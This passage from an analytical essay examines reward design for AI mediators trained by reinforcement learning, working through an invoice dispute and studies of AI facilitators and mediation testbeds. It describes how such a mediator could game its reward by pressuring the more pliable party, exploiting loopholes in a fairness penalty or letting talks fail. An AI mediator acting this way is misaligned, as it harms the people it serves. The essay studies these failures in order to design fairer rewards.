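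| Plan (illustration) | Chance of a deal | Joint gain | Smallest gain | Nash product | Zone rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle at $900 | 89% | 89 | −266 | about −106,000 | 0 |
| Settle at $800 | 54% | 54 | −108 | about −32,500 | 0 |
| Settle at $600 | 20% | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Settle at $550 | 16% | 16 | 8 | 395 | 0.16 |

A mediator trained on joint gain would send every message to the homeowner and settle at $900, as it would with an agreement reward. The zone rule prevents the homeowner's loss but not the uneven pressure. All prices in the zone earn the same reward, so the mediator would choose the one it can reach most often, $600, and the contractor would take the whole saving. Only rewards based on the smallest gain or the Nash product favour $550.

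The mediator aiming for $550 fails in 84% of its talks, and each party gains only about $8 on average.

Training may also struggle to get that far. Suppose an untrained mediator presses both parties equally, and a group of eight practice runs produces five deals at $800 and three failures. With the smallest gain as the reward, each deal scores −200 and each failure 0, so the group average is −125 and each failure scores 125 points above it. The update then makes failures more likely. The mediator might learn to let talks collapse before it ever reached a deal inside the zone, leaving it with no good deals to learn from. Training it first to imitate records of balanced settlements would make this less likely.

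### Working out what each deal is worth

Outside a simulator, somebody has to estimate both walk-away values and, in disputes over more than money, how much each party values each term.

Mediator.ai, an online service launched in April 2026, uses a language model to estimate how much each party values a set of terms. The launch post, *Mediator.ai* (sanity, 2026), traces the idea to its developer's experience of drawing up a prenuptial agreement with a human mediator, when there seemed to be no systematic way to reach the final terms. Nash's solution needs a function that turns any set of terms into a number for each party, and even experts struggle to write one. According to the post, language models are poor at producing such numbers directly but good at judging which of two drafts a person would prefer, and many such comparisons can be combined into an estimate. A model interviews each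 party, and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best drafts, searches for an agreement that all of them are likely to accept. The post reports no tests of the agreements.

Comparisons between drafts do not determine the scale or the zero point of each party's numbers. The price that maximizes the Nash product does not depend on the scale. If the mediator counted every dollar of the homeowner's gain twice, the product would double at every price, and $550 would still be best. The price that maximizes the smallest gain would move to about $567, where *p* − 500 equals 2 × (600 − *p*). Joint gain would become 700 − *p*, so a mediator maximizing it would push the price as low as it could, past the contractor's limit. A commenter replying to sanity made the general point that a party who inflates the importance of everything gets nothing extra from Nash's rule.

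The zero point matters because gains are measured from the walk-away value. A model that only compares drafts with one another cannot determine that value, so the comparisons must also include leaving without a deal.

Some theorists try to avoid assigning numbers to the parties' preferences. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, the mediator knows only which direction each party would most like the terms to move. Under certain conditions, the method provably ends at terms that no small change would improve for everyone. In the invoice dispute, the contractor wants a higher price and the homeowner a lower one, so every price meets that test, including $900.

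### Overstating a walk-away value

The contractor in the invoice dispute has a reason to mislead the mediator. His true walk-away value is $500. If he convinces the mediator that it is $580, perhaps by claiming that a debt buyer has offered him that much for the bill, the zone appears to run from $580 to $600. The Nash product is then highest at $590 instead of $550. By the mediator's estimate, each side gains $10, but the contractor actually gains $90.

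With money as the only issue, the Nash split lies halfway between the two limits:

settlement = (contractor's stated limit + homeowner's stated limit) / 2

Each dollar the contractor adds to his limit therefore brings him fifty cents. Rewarding the smallest gain has the same result. Under the zone rule, however, a stated limit of $580 makes a $550 deal look harmful, so the mediator earns nothing for proposing it.

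The contractor can gain more by lying about the court award, because both sides' limits depend on it. Suppose he persuades the mediator that the court would award $630 instead of $550. His limit then appears to be $580 and the homeowner's $680, so the Nash split is $630. He gains $80, twice as much as from the false offer, and the homeowner pays $30 more than court would really cost her. An independent estimate of the award would prevent this, but it would not show whether the debt buyer exists.

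Exaggeration carries some risk. If the contractor claims more than $600, the mediator finds no zone and sends both parties to court, where the contractor collects $500. The same happens if he claims $580 and the homeowner claims she can pay no more than $560. Splitting the difference between stated limits is the midpoint rule from the grocery talks, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies it will miss some worthwhile deals when neither side can be sure one exists.

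A developer can protect the training signal by calculating it from the simulator's true values, which the simulated parties cannot change. The mediator still sees only what the parties say. If they always stated their limits honestly in training, it would get no practice in doubting them, and a contractor who invented a debt buyer might well deceive it. Training it with parties that sometimes lie, and scoring it on the true gains, would reward it for checking their claims.

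### Unequal walk-away values

Even if everyone is honest, the parties may have unequal alternatives to a deal. Suppose the homeowner would lose $100 in wages by going to court. Walking away would then cost her $700, so the zone would run from $500 to $700. The Nash product and the smallest gain would both be highest at $600. She would pay $50 more than before for the same work on the same contract because going to court would cost her wages.

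Nash's rule can also favour the party that needs the money less. Suppose the homeowner's satisfaction grows with the square root of her gain, so that the first $25 she saves brings her 5 units and the first $100 only 10. If the mediator multiplies the contractor's dollars by her units, the product

(*p* − 500) × √(600 − *p*)

is highest at about $567. In the original dispute, then, she pays $17 more because the first few dollars matter most to her and she is easily satisfied with a small saving.

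Readers of the Mediator.ai launch post argued about this. One commenter replying to sanity objected that the method doesn't account for power, and that a party who is indifferent to something can hold out over it when the other side cares deeply. Others answered that Nash's rule already takes power into account, and that only an outside force such as the state can change it. A stronger party would have no reason to use a mediator that reduced its power unless forced to.

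That reply is right about the limits of the zone. A contractor who can collect $500 in court will refuse $450, however fair it looks. But it does not justify the midpoint, because a mediator is free to aim anywhere between $500 and $700. It could use the expected award as its target:

*r* = 50 − |*p* − 550| for a deal, 0 for no deal

In the original dispute, this is the same as the smallest gain. For the homeowner who would lose wages, it still picks $550, which both sides prefer to court. If both sides would get the same award, the award always lies inside the zone, because the cost of going to court puts the contractor's limit below it and the homeowner's above it. But the mediator needs a reliable estimate of what a court would decide, which may not exist for a quarrel between flatmates.

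The choice of reference point also divided readers of Mediator.ai's own example, in which two people run a bakery. They had agreed to share it equally, but one of them now wants 70%, and the service suggests 60/40 with a way back to equal shares. Several commenters thought this rewarded the partner who made the demand. Others pointed out that the other partner, the baker, had taken another job and no longer worked on the business full-time. The 60/40 split is a loss for him compared with the original agreement, but it may be a gain for both partners compared with the collapse of the bakery. Nash's rule takes the reference point as given, so it cannot determine which comparison is right.

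### Approval ratings instead of gains

Other systems reward the parties' approval of a text. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, recruited groups of four or five people in Britain, who wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters drafted 16 statements that the group might accept. A second model predicted how far each person would agree with each statement, and a program picked the statement with the best combined score. They combined the scores with a family of formulas:

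*W*(α) = (average of *u*^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

Here *u* is one person's predicted agreement, and α sets how much weight the formula gives to the least satisfied person. At α = 0, *W* is the plain average. At α = 1, it is the *n*th root of the product of *n* people's scores, which ranks outcomes as the Nash product does. As α grows, *W* approaches the lowest score. In the invoice dispute, a settlement at $520 gives gains of $20 and $80, so *W* is 50 for α = 0, 40 for α = 1, 32 for α = 2 and close to 20 for a very large α. A settlement at $550 gives each side a gain of $50, so *W* is 50 for every α.

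Bakker and colleagues used the average for their main tests. On questions that divided a group, the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8% of rounds, compared with 31.9% when the same model skipped the selection step. A separate experiment compared the average, the product and the minimum, and no formula's statements scored highest on the measure it was meant to maximize. The only difference clearly beyond chance was that statements chosen by the average scored higher for the least satisfied member than statements chosen to please that member. They argue that choosing by the average already helps the strongest dissenters, so the formulas lead to much the same result.

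The predicting model's training suggests another possible reason. The model learned to predict which of two statements a person would prefer, and in the usual form of this training only the difference between the two scores matters. Adding five points to all of one person's scores changes neither the model's predictions nor which statement has the best average, but it can change which statement has the best minimum or product. Nothing in the training fixes a common zero for different people, so the formulas meant to protect the worst-off person may have used poorly defined numbers.

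Such formulas also count only the people whose views are fed into them. When Bakker and colleagues silently left out some members' opinions, those members rated the statements about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than the others did. *Bargaining Over Bias*, a 2026 study of negotiations over fairness settings for AI systems, reports about 60% higher welfare from a protocol that combines medians with the Nash solution. But it counts only the satisfaction of the stakeholders who negotiate, not that of other people the AI system later affects.

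The Habermas Machine, a successor to Bakker and colleagues' system, replaced the combined score with a simulated election. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Botvinick and Summerfield, 2024) tested it on small groups discussing social and political questions. The system drafts many statements and predicts how each person would rank them. It then counts the predicted rankings with a ranked-voting method and shows the group the winner. People write critiques, and the process runs again.

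The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* gives a reason for preferring the election. Adding up scores assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, which may help people who overstate how much they like or dislike an option. In an election, each person submits one ranking, so nobody gains influence simply by sounding more upset. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any ranked-voting rule over three or more options can reward a false ranking unless one person dictates the result.

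The method would not help with the invoice, however. The contractor always prefers a higher price and the homeowner a lower one, so any two prices tie at one vote each. If court is added as an option, both parties prefer $550 to court, but $900 still ties with both $550 and court. If the program dropped every price that either party ranked below court, only the zone of agreement would remain, and the program would have no way to choose within it.

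The 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and Tessler and colleagues found that groups were less divided after the discussion. But participants were endorsing statements of opinion, so agreeing cost them no money and refusing had no clear downside. The systems also chose among finished drafts by predicted approval. Neither was trained over thousands of conversations to persuade a reluctant party to agree, so their results are weak evidence about a mediator trained to do so with reinforcement learning.

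*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* also raises problems that would carry over to disputes. The model that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for those who write non-standard English, and its mistakes would reduce their influence. In large groups, a system that optimises for endorsement may produce short, bland statements, and two sides in a dispute might likewise sign a text that settles little. The essay suggests showing people the model's predictions so that they can correct them. In the invoice dispute, the homeowner would then see the mediator's estimate that she could pay $700. *Computation and Deliberation*, a reply on the blog of the computing journal Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships in a deliberation. Approval of a final text does not measure those relationships.

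### Mediators that the parties can refuse

A mediator can also learn what the parties would get without it. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained mediators by reinforcement learning in simple games without conversation. Each agent first decides whether to commit, which means letting the mediator choose its move. Agents keep their own rewards and learn to commit only when doing so increases them. They can refuse to commit, but they have no limits to misstate.

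In one game, each of three agents has one unit that it can keep or contribute. The program doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all three. If everyone contributes, each agent gains 1. If only two do, each contributor gains 1/3 and the agent that kept its unit gains 4/3. A mediator trained only on the total reward of its members contributes for them whenever two or more commit, so the third agent does best by staying out.

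Ivanov and colleagues added two constraints. Committing must be worth at least as much to an agent as staying out, and an agent that stays out must not do better than if it had committed. Under the second constraint, the mediator in this game should contribute 75% of the time when it has only two members. The outsider can then expect a reward of 1, the same as it would get by joining. The trained mediator contributed 77% of the time. The table shows average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

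| Agents in the game | No mediator | Trained on total reward | Trained with both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

With ten or more agents, the mediator that ignored their incentives was almost useless because few agents committed to it. The constraints mattered less when commitments lasted longer. In a repeated version of the three-agent game, binding agents for ten rounds at a time raised the average reward without constraints from 0.145 to 0.963. Being able to leave at any moment therefore protects a party much more than signing up for the whole process.

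The constraint on committing resembles the zone of agreement, since it requires that nobody do worse with the mediator than without it. During training it works as a weight that rises when an agent would be better off outside. For the homeowner, the mediator's reward would be

*r* = *g*_C + *g*_H + λ_H × *g*_H

where λ_H increases as long as her average gain is negative. In the model of pressure used above, the mediator's best price would stay at $900 until λ_H reached about 0.2. It would then fall, reaching $600 at a weight of about 0.5. At that price her gain is zero, so the weight stops rising. The constraint would remove her loss and leave the contractor with the entire saving, as the zone rule does.

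It would also protect her only on average. Ivanov and colleagues found that one weight per agent was enough in their games, where an agent does not change character between rounds. If a developer trained a dispute mediator with a single weight for all homeowners, the mediator could settle at $700 with the pliable ones and at $500 with an equal number of firm ones. The average gain would be zero, so the constraint would hold, but every pliable homeowner would pay $100 more than going to court would cost. To prevent that, the developer would have to apply the constraint to each dispute separately, which again requires a walk-away value for each homeowner.

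## Rewards based on how the parties were treated

Rewards based on the terms of an agreement require an estimate of what each party would get by walking away. A developer without that estimate could instead ask the parties how the mediation went, or check whether the mediator treats a party the same way whichever side that party is on.

### Learning from participants' ratings

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, used people's ratings to improve an AI facilitator, which guides a group's conversation without taking sides. In their study, 432 people took part in teams of three. Each team held three text chats, one to discuss a contested policy, one to choose a charity to receive $3 and one to negotiate over up to $10 of real money, for a total of 432 recorded conversations. After each conversation, participants rated on five-point scales how safe and how heard they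 had felt, how much friction there had been and how useful the facilitator was, and they explained their ratings in their own words.

In these conversations the facilitator followed separate instructions that the researchers had written for each task. The learning process replaced these instructions with a single list of rules, called a playbook, without changing the language model. One model read ten conversations at a time, with the ratings and comments, and drew lessons from them. Another turned the lessons into rules. At selected points in other recorded conversations, the facilitator then decided whether to speak and what to say, once with the new playbook and once with the previous one. A judge model picked the better decision. The program deleted rules that the judge repeatedly blamed in its explanations or that the facilitator had stopped using. After 30 rounds, 53 rules remained.

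The ratings were therefore not a reward in the strict sense. They influenced what the rules said, but the judge had more influence on which rules were kept. The judge's first version agreed poorly with human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Learning from that judge produced a rule that the facilitator must speak at fixed intervals, which no annotator had endorsed. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to make it first classify the conversation as productive, shallow, confused, stalled, hostile or settled, and its kappa rose to 0.70. They seem to have measured this on the same 50 decisions that guided the rewrite, so agreement on new decisions may be lower.

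The judge preferred the playbook to the researchers' instructions 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half, on 736 decisions from 29 teams that played no part in the learning. The researchers then tried the playbook live in 462 conversations with 154 new teams. Average reported friction fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on the five-point scale, and the facilitator sent about a quarter fewer messages. Members of the same team also gave more similar ratings, with the variance within teams falling from 0.81 to 0.66 for friction.

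The smaller spread may be weak evidence of fairness, because ratings have less room to differ when their average moves closer to the end of the scale. Liu and colleagues make this point about the ratings of the facilitator, which became more spread out as their averages fell away from the top. It applies equally to friction, whose average moved towards the bottom. The comparison was also not randomised. The second group of teams came later, and its members were more sceptical of AI from the start. They rated the new facilitator less useful (3.66 against 3.96), and adjusting for their earlier attitudes reduced that difference but did not remove it.

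### Whether the weaker negotiators gained

The negotiation task gave its three players unequal power. Players A and B could share $9, A and C could share $7, B and C could share $5, or all three could share $10. Anyone left out got nothing. C had the weakest position, since A and B gained only one extra dollar by including C. In any three-way split, at least one pair could get more by dropping the third player. The amounts available to the three pairs add up to $21, but the pairs' shares of a three-way split add up to only $20, because each player belongs to two pairs.

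Liu and colleagues do not report how much A, B and C received on average, so the paper doesn't show whether the playbook helped the weaker players. In both studies, about 90% of teams agreed on who would share the money. The proportion of those agreements whose shares added up correctly fell from 84.6% to 76.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Agreements that left some of the money unclaimed rose from 3 of 130 to 12 of 138, perhaps because the quieter facilitator corrected fewer mistakes.

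The researchers could make the missing comparison without a new experiment. They recorded each player's role and the agreed split. Before the talks they asked each player for an ideal share and a walk-away point, and afterwards they asked how satisfied the player was with the result. They could calculate C's average share under each facilitator, count the players who accepted less than their own walk-away point, and see how satisfied those players said they were.

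In the one negotiation the paper prints in full, all three players wanted an equal split, but the whole-dollar rule made that impossible. A, who had the strongest position, offered to take $2 and leave $4 each for the others. The facilitator, still using the researchers' original instructions, asked B and C whether they agreed and closed the deal. A could have offered B the same $4 out of $9 and kept $5. A may simply have been generous, but the facilitator did not ask.

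The learning process treated concessions like this inconsistently. Under the judge's instructions, an early "I can go with that if you want" counts as shallow agreement, not a settled decision. But the model that drew lessons from the conversations had instructions to treat a generous concession as a sign that agreement was near, and to "Validate the compromise immediately and lock in the agreement". The final playbook has one rule to challenge shallow concessions early in a session and ask the person for their original reasons, and another to leave quick and enthusiastic agreement alone. A third rule, for groups deadlocked by one person's demands, is to restate what everyone loses if they fail to agree. This seemingly neutral reminder puts the most pressure on whoever fears failure most, who may not be the person making the demands.

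### Satisfied with a poor deal

People can be content with a bad deal, which is the main objection to using their ratings as a reward. In the invoice dispute, suppose that the homeowner overestimates what court would cost her and is easily satisfied, while the contractor feels entitled to his full demand. They might rate two settlements like this:

| Settlement (illustration) | Contractor's rating | Homeowner's rating | Average | Lower of the two |
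|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| $550 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The average rating is higher at $900, and so is the lower of the two ratings, which a developer might use as the reward to protect the less happy party. The two ratings are also closer together at $900, so a reward for similar experiences would be higher there too. Whenever the firm party is harder to please, ratings can reward the mediator for giving it what it wants.

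Simulated disputes show how much ratings depend on temperament. The table adds three conflict styles from *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* to the competing and accommodating styles discussed earlier. The simulation assigned each style either to one party or to all of them, and satisfaction is scored out of 100.

| Style | Success, one party | Satisfaction, one party | Success, all parties | Satisfaction, all parties |
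|---|---|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 82% | 54.8 | 82% | 54.8 |
| Collaborating | 93% | 57.7 | 99% | 61.1 |
| Compromising | 95% | 55.7 | 99% | 58.7 |
| Accommodating | 88% | 54.2 | 97% | 53.4 |
| Avoiding | 54% | 49.6 | 37% | 44.7 |
| Competing | 29% | 43.2 | 11% | 35.0 |

If a lone accommodating party usually accepted worse terms, the average rating barely reflected it. The mediator was the same in every row, so most of the variation in satisfaction comes from the parties. The subject of the dispute also matters, since satisfaction fell to 31.2 when the researchers rewrote the disputes to emphasise misconduct such as deception. A developer who used ratings as a reward would have to compare them only between runs of the same dispute with the same parties. Otherwise, the mediator would be rewarded mostly for easy cases.

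A judge model's estimate of how likely the dispute was to end up in court has a similar problem. The estimate was lowest, at 16.75 out of 100, when every party was accommodating. Mediators often aim to keep people out of court, but rewarding low litigation risk also rewards bad terms when the party who gets them would never sue.

Asking for ratings later would help in some cases. A month after signing, the homeowner may have spoken to a lawyer and learned that court would have cost her about $600. But many people won't answer a second survey, those who do may be unusually angry or pleased, and a training run can't wait a month for each score. A simulated homeowner won't learn anything on her own after the conversation, but a developer could give her the court estimate once the talks are over and ask her to rate the deal again.

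It would be better to inform the homeowner before she signs. The mediation service could ask each side for its limit before the mediator writes anything, show both sides the same neutral estimate of the award and costs, and let them revise their limits. The reward would then count a party's rating only if the deal fell within that party's revised limit. If $900 fell outside the homeowner's revised limit and she still signed at that amount, her rating would not count. This rule requires estimating walk-away values, which ratings were meant to avoid. Like the zone rule, it also lets the mediator settle at $600 with an easily pleased homeowner.

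### The swap test

An evaluator can check for even-handedness with a swap test, which does not rely on what the parties say about their experience. The evaluator runs the same dispute twice with the parties' temperaments exchanged and compares the terms. In one run the homeowner is pliable and the contractor firm, and in the other they switch. The bill, the opening positions, the likely award and the court costs stay the same.

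gap = | price when the homeowner is pliable − price when the contractor is pliable |

Neither party's case has changed, so a mediator that responds only to the strength of the cases should reach the same price both times. As in the earlier model of pressure, the pliable party concedes $50 per message and the firm party concedes $10.

A mediator that presses only the pliable side settles at $900 when that side is the homeowner and at $300 when it is the contractor, a gap of $600. Sending ten messages to each side gives $800 or $400, so this form of equal treatment narrows the gap by only a third, to $400. A mediator that bases the settlement on the parties' walk-away values reaches $550 in both runs.

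The average price would not reveal any of this. The mediator that presses only the pliable side and the one that sends each side the same number of messages both average $600 over the two runs, which is inside the zone of agreement. An evaluator could look at thousands of disputes with a mixture of temperaments and find nothing wrong with the average, even though individual homeowners and contractors lost hundreds of dollars.

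A gap of zero does not prove that a mediator is fair either. A mediator that always settled at $900 would have no gap, because it would favour the contractor whatever his temperament. The evaluator therefore needs to measure the parties' gains as well as the gap.

### What the parties would do without a mediator

Pliable people also give way without a mediator, so the mediator may not be responsible for the whole gap. To isolate the mediator's effect, the evaluator has to run both versions of the dispute again without a mediator and subtract the gap between those settlements. If the parties would settle on their own at $750 when the homeowner is pliable and at $450 when the contractor is, the evaluator would subtract $300.

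| Mediator (illustration) | Price, homeowner pliable | Price, contractor pliable | Gap | Gap added by the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $750 | $450 | $300 | – |
| Presses only the pliable side | $900 | $300 | $600 | $300 |
| Equal numbers of messages | $800 | $400 | $400 | $100 |
| Settles by walk-away values | $550 | $550 | $0 | −$300 |

Without the first row, a mediator with a gap of $200 would look biased even though it had made the outcome depend less on temperament.

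Testbeds that also run negotiations without a mediator show how far the parties can get on their own. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) simulated negotiations among several parties over several issues, using six teaching cases from Harvard Law School. A model scored how far the parties agreed, and the main measure was how much that score rose during the talks. *ProMediate* tested each setting with no mediator, with a simple one, and with one instructed to look for misunderstandings, anger, faulty reasoning and poor communication.

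| Parties' style | No mediator | Simple mediator | Mediator with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.74% | 20.13% | 22.59% |
| Avoiding | 17.49% | 14.31% | 13.25% |
| None assigned | 11.36% | 10.93% | 11.39% |
| Competing | 6.83% | 7.01% | 10.65% |

With accommodating parties, agreement rose by 22.59% under the more elaborate mediator, but it rose about five sixths as much with no mediator. With avoiding parties, both mediators did worse than none. Each figure is an average over 30 conversations, and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

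Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, build the subtraction into their score. They had eight language models mediate 40 simulated disputes based on real public conflicts, and compared each mediation with a run of the same dispute without a mediator:

consensus gain = 100 × (*S*_med − *S*_unmed) / (1 − *S*_unmed)

Here *S* is the final level of agreement, from 0 to 1, measured with and without a mediator. The best model closed only 34.4% of the remaining disagreement on average.

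Dividing by the remaining disagreement can exaggerate small changes when little disagreement is left. If the parties would reach 0.95 alone and reach 0.90 with a mediator, the gain is −100, although agreement has fallen by only 0.05. This might explain the surprising result that making the parties accommodating lowered the mediators' gains by 13.8 to 66.8 points, about as much as making them competitive did. Accommodating parties may have agreed on most things without a mediator.

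The choice of disputes may also have affected the comparison. Yun and colleagues kept only disputes that failed in all three trial runs without a mediator. Some of those would have gone better on a fourth attempt by luck. If the comparison for the standard disputes uses one of the trial runs, as their description suggests, it overstates how much the mediators helped. An evaluator running a swap test should select the disputes first and then run fresh talks without a mediator for the comparison.

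### Using the gap as a training penalty

A developer could run each training dispute twice with the temperaments exchanged and give both runs a shared reward:

*r* = average deal reward − *w* × gap / 600

Each run earns 1 for a deal and 0 for no deal, $600 is the widest gap the opening positions allow, and *w* is the weight of the penalty. Subtracting the gap that arises without a mediator would make no difference, because that gap is the same whatever the mediator does and would shift every plan's score equally. If the developer penalised only the part of the gap above that level, the mediator could keep, without penalty, as much bias as the parties had on their own.

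The obvious version has a loophole, because a gap exists only when both runs end in a deal. The table uses the pressure model's chances of agreement and sets *w* at 2.

| Plan (illustration) | Prices in the two runs | Average agreement rate | Reward if only pairs of deals have a gap | Reward if a failed run counts as zero gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press only the pliable side | $900 and $300 | 89% | −0.69 | −0.89 |
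| Equal numbers of messages | $800 and $400 | 54% | 0.15 | −0.18 |
| Aim for $900 both times | $900 and $900 | 47% | 0.47 | −0.53 |
| Aim for $550 both times | $550 and $550 | 21% | 0.21 | 0.15 |

In the fourth column, the best of these plans is to aim for $900 whatever the temperaments. The mediator gets a deal 89% of the time with a pliable homeowner and 5% of the time with a firm one, and never incurs a penalty because the price never varies. Pliable homeowners would be no better off than under a pure agreement reward.

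The last column closes the loophole by measuring the gap in gains instead of prices. If the homeowner pays $900 in one run and goes to court in the other, her gain differs by $300 between the runs and the contractor's by $400, so the gap is the average, $350. When both runs end in a deal, this gives the same figure as comparing prices. Aiming for $550 now scores best, including against letting every talk fail, which scores zero. If *w* is below about 1, however, equal numbers of messages would again score better.

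The repaired penalty requires each party's walk-away value, which a developer has in a simulator. Learning would also be noisy, because both runs in a pair share one score, so a good run paired with a bad one gets the same penalty.

### Temperament in simulators and in people

None of the existing testbeds runs a swap test, though some come close.

| Testbed | Who gets a temperament | Run without a mediator | What it measures |
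|---|---|---|---|
| *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* | One party or all | Not reported | Acceptance, satisfaction, agreement on issues, litigation risk |
| *ProMediate* | The whole group shares one conflict style | Yes | Change in agreement |
| *SoCRATES* | Both sides share a conflict style, but each can have its own emotional reactivity | Yes | Agreement compared with no mediator |

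The Chinese legal simulator, *AgentMediation*, is the easiest to adapt. It accepts disputes written by the user, so a researcher could enter the invoice dispute and swap the parties' styles as suggested earlier, but would have to add a run without a mediator and record the price. *SoCRATES* already pairs calm parties with reactive ones, but counts both orders of the pair as one condition. Running the two orders separately would give a swap test for anger, but not for readiness to concede. *SoCRATES* also gives each party private weights for the issues and a fallback if talks fail, so a researcher could estimate each side's result. *ProMediate* never pairs a firm party with a pliable one.

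The checks on these simulated temperaments mostly test whether readers can recognise them. In *ProMediate*, volunteers rated how well 60 conversations reflected the assigned style, and the average was 3.61 out of 5. For *SoCRATES*, crowdworkers read pairs of conversations and picked the one with the more reactive party. They were right 87.2% of the time when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the parties and 70.4% of the time when the weakest model did, while guessing would give 50%. These checks do not validate the prices a swap test compares, because a model can play a stubborn person convincingly without conceding at the rate a stubborn person would.

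Kwon and colleagues found that agreeableness had a significant effect on points only in simulated parties. A mediator could therefore pass a swap test with simulated parties and still pressure whichever real person gave way.

During learning, GUIDE replays recorded conversations instead of simulating people. At each selected point, the program works out what the new playbook would do, and the conversation then continues with what the original facilitator did. The method can therefore compare single messages, but it cannot show whether a message would have made someone concede, which a swap test requires. GUIDE also found that judging decisions one at a time favoured silence, and that participants whose high expectations were disappointed had tended to get a facilitator that spoke less.

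Since an experimenter can't swap two people's temperaments, they would vary the roles instead. They would use a practice negotiation to identify people who concede easily, pair each with someone who doesn't, and toss a coin to decide who plays the homeowner. Half of the pairs would have a mediator. The gap is the difference in average price between pairs where the person who concedes easily plays the homeowner and pairs where the other person does.

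Suppose settlement prices have a standard deviation of $150 and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a mediator that adds $100 to the gap. Each of the four groups would then need about 71 deals. If half of the disputes settle, as in Hale and Gratch's experiment, the experimenter would need about 560 disputes and 1,130 people. The two GUIDE studies together recruited 894 people.
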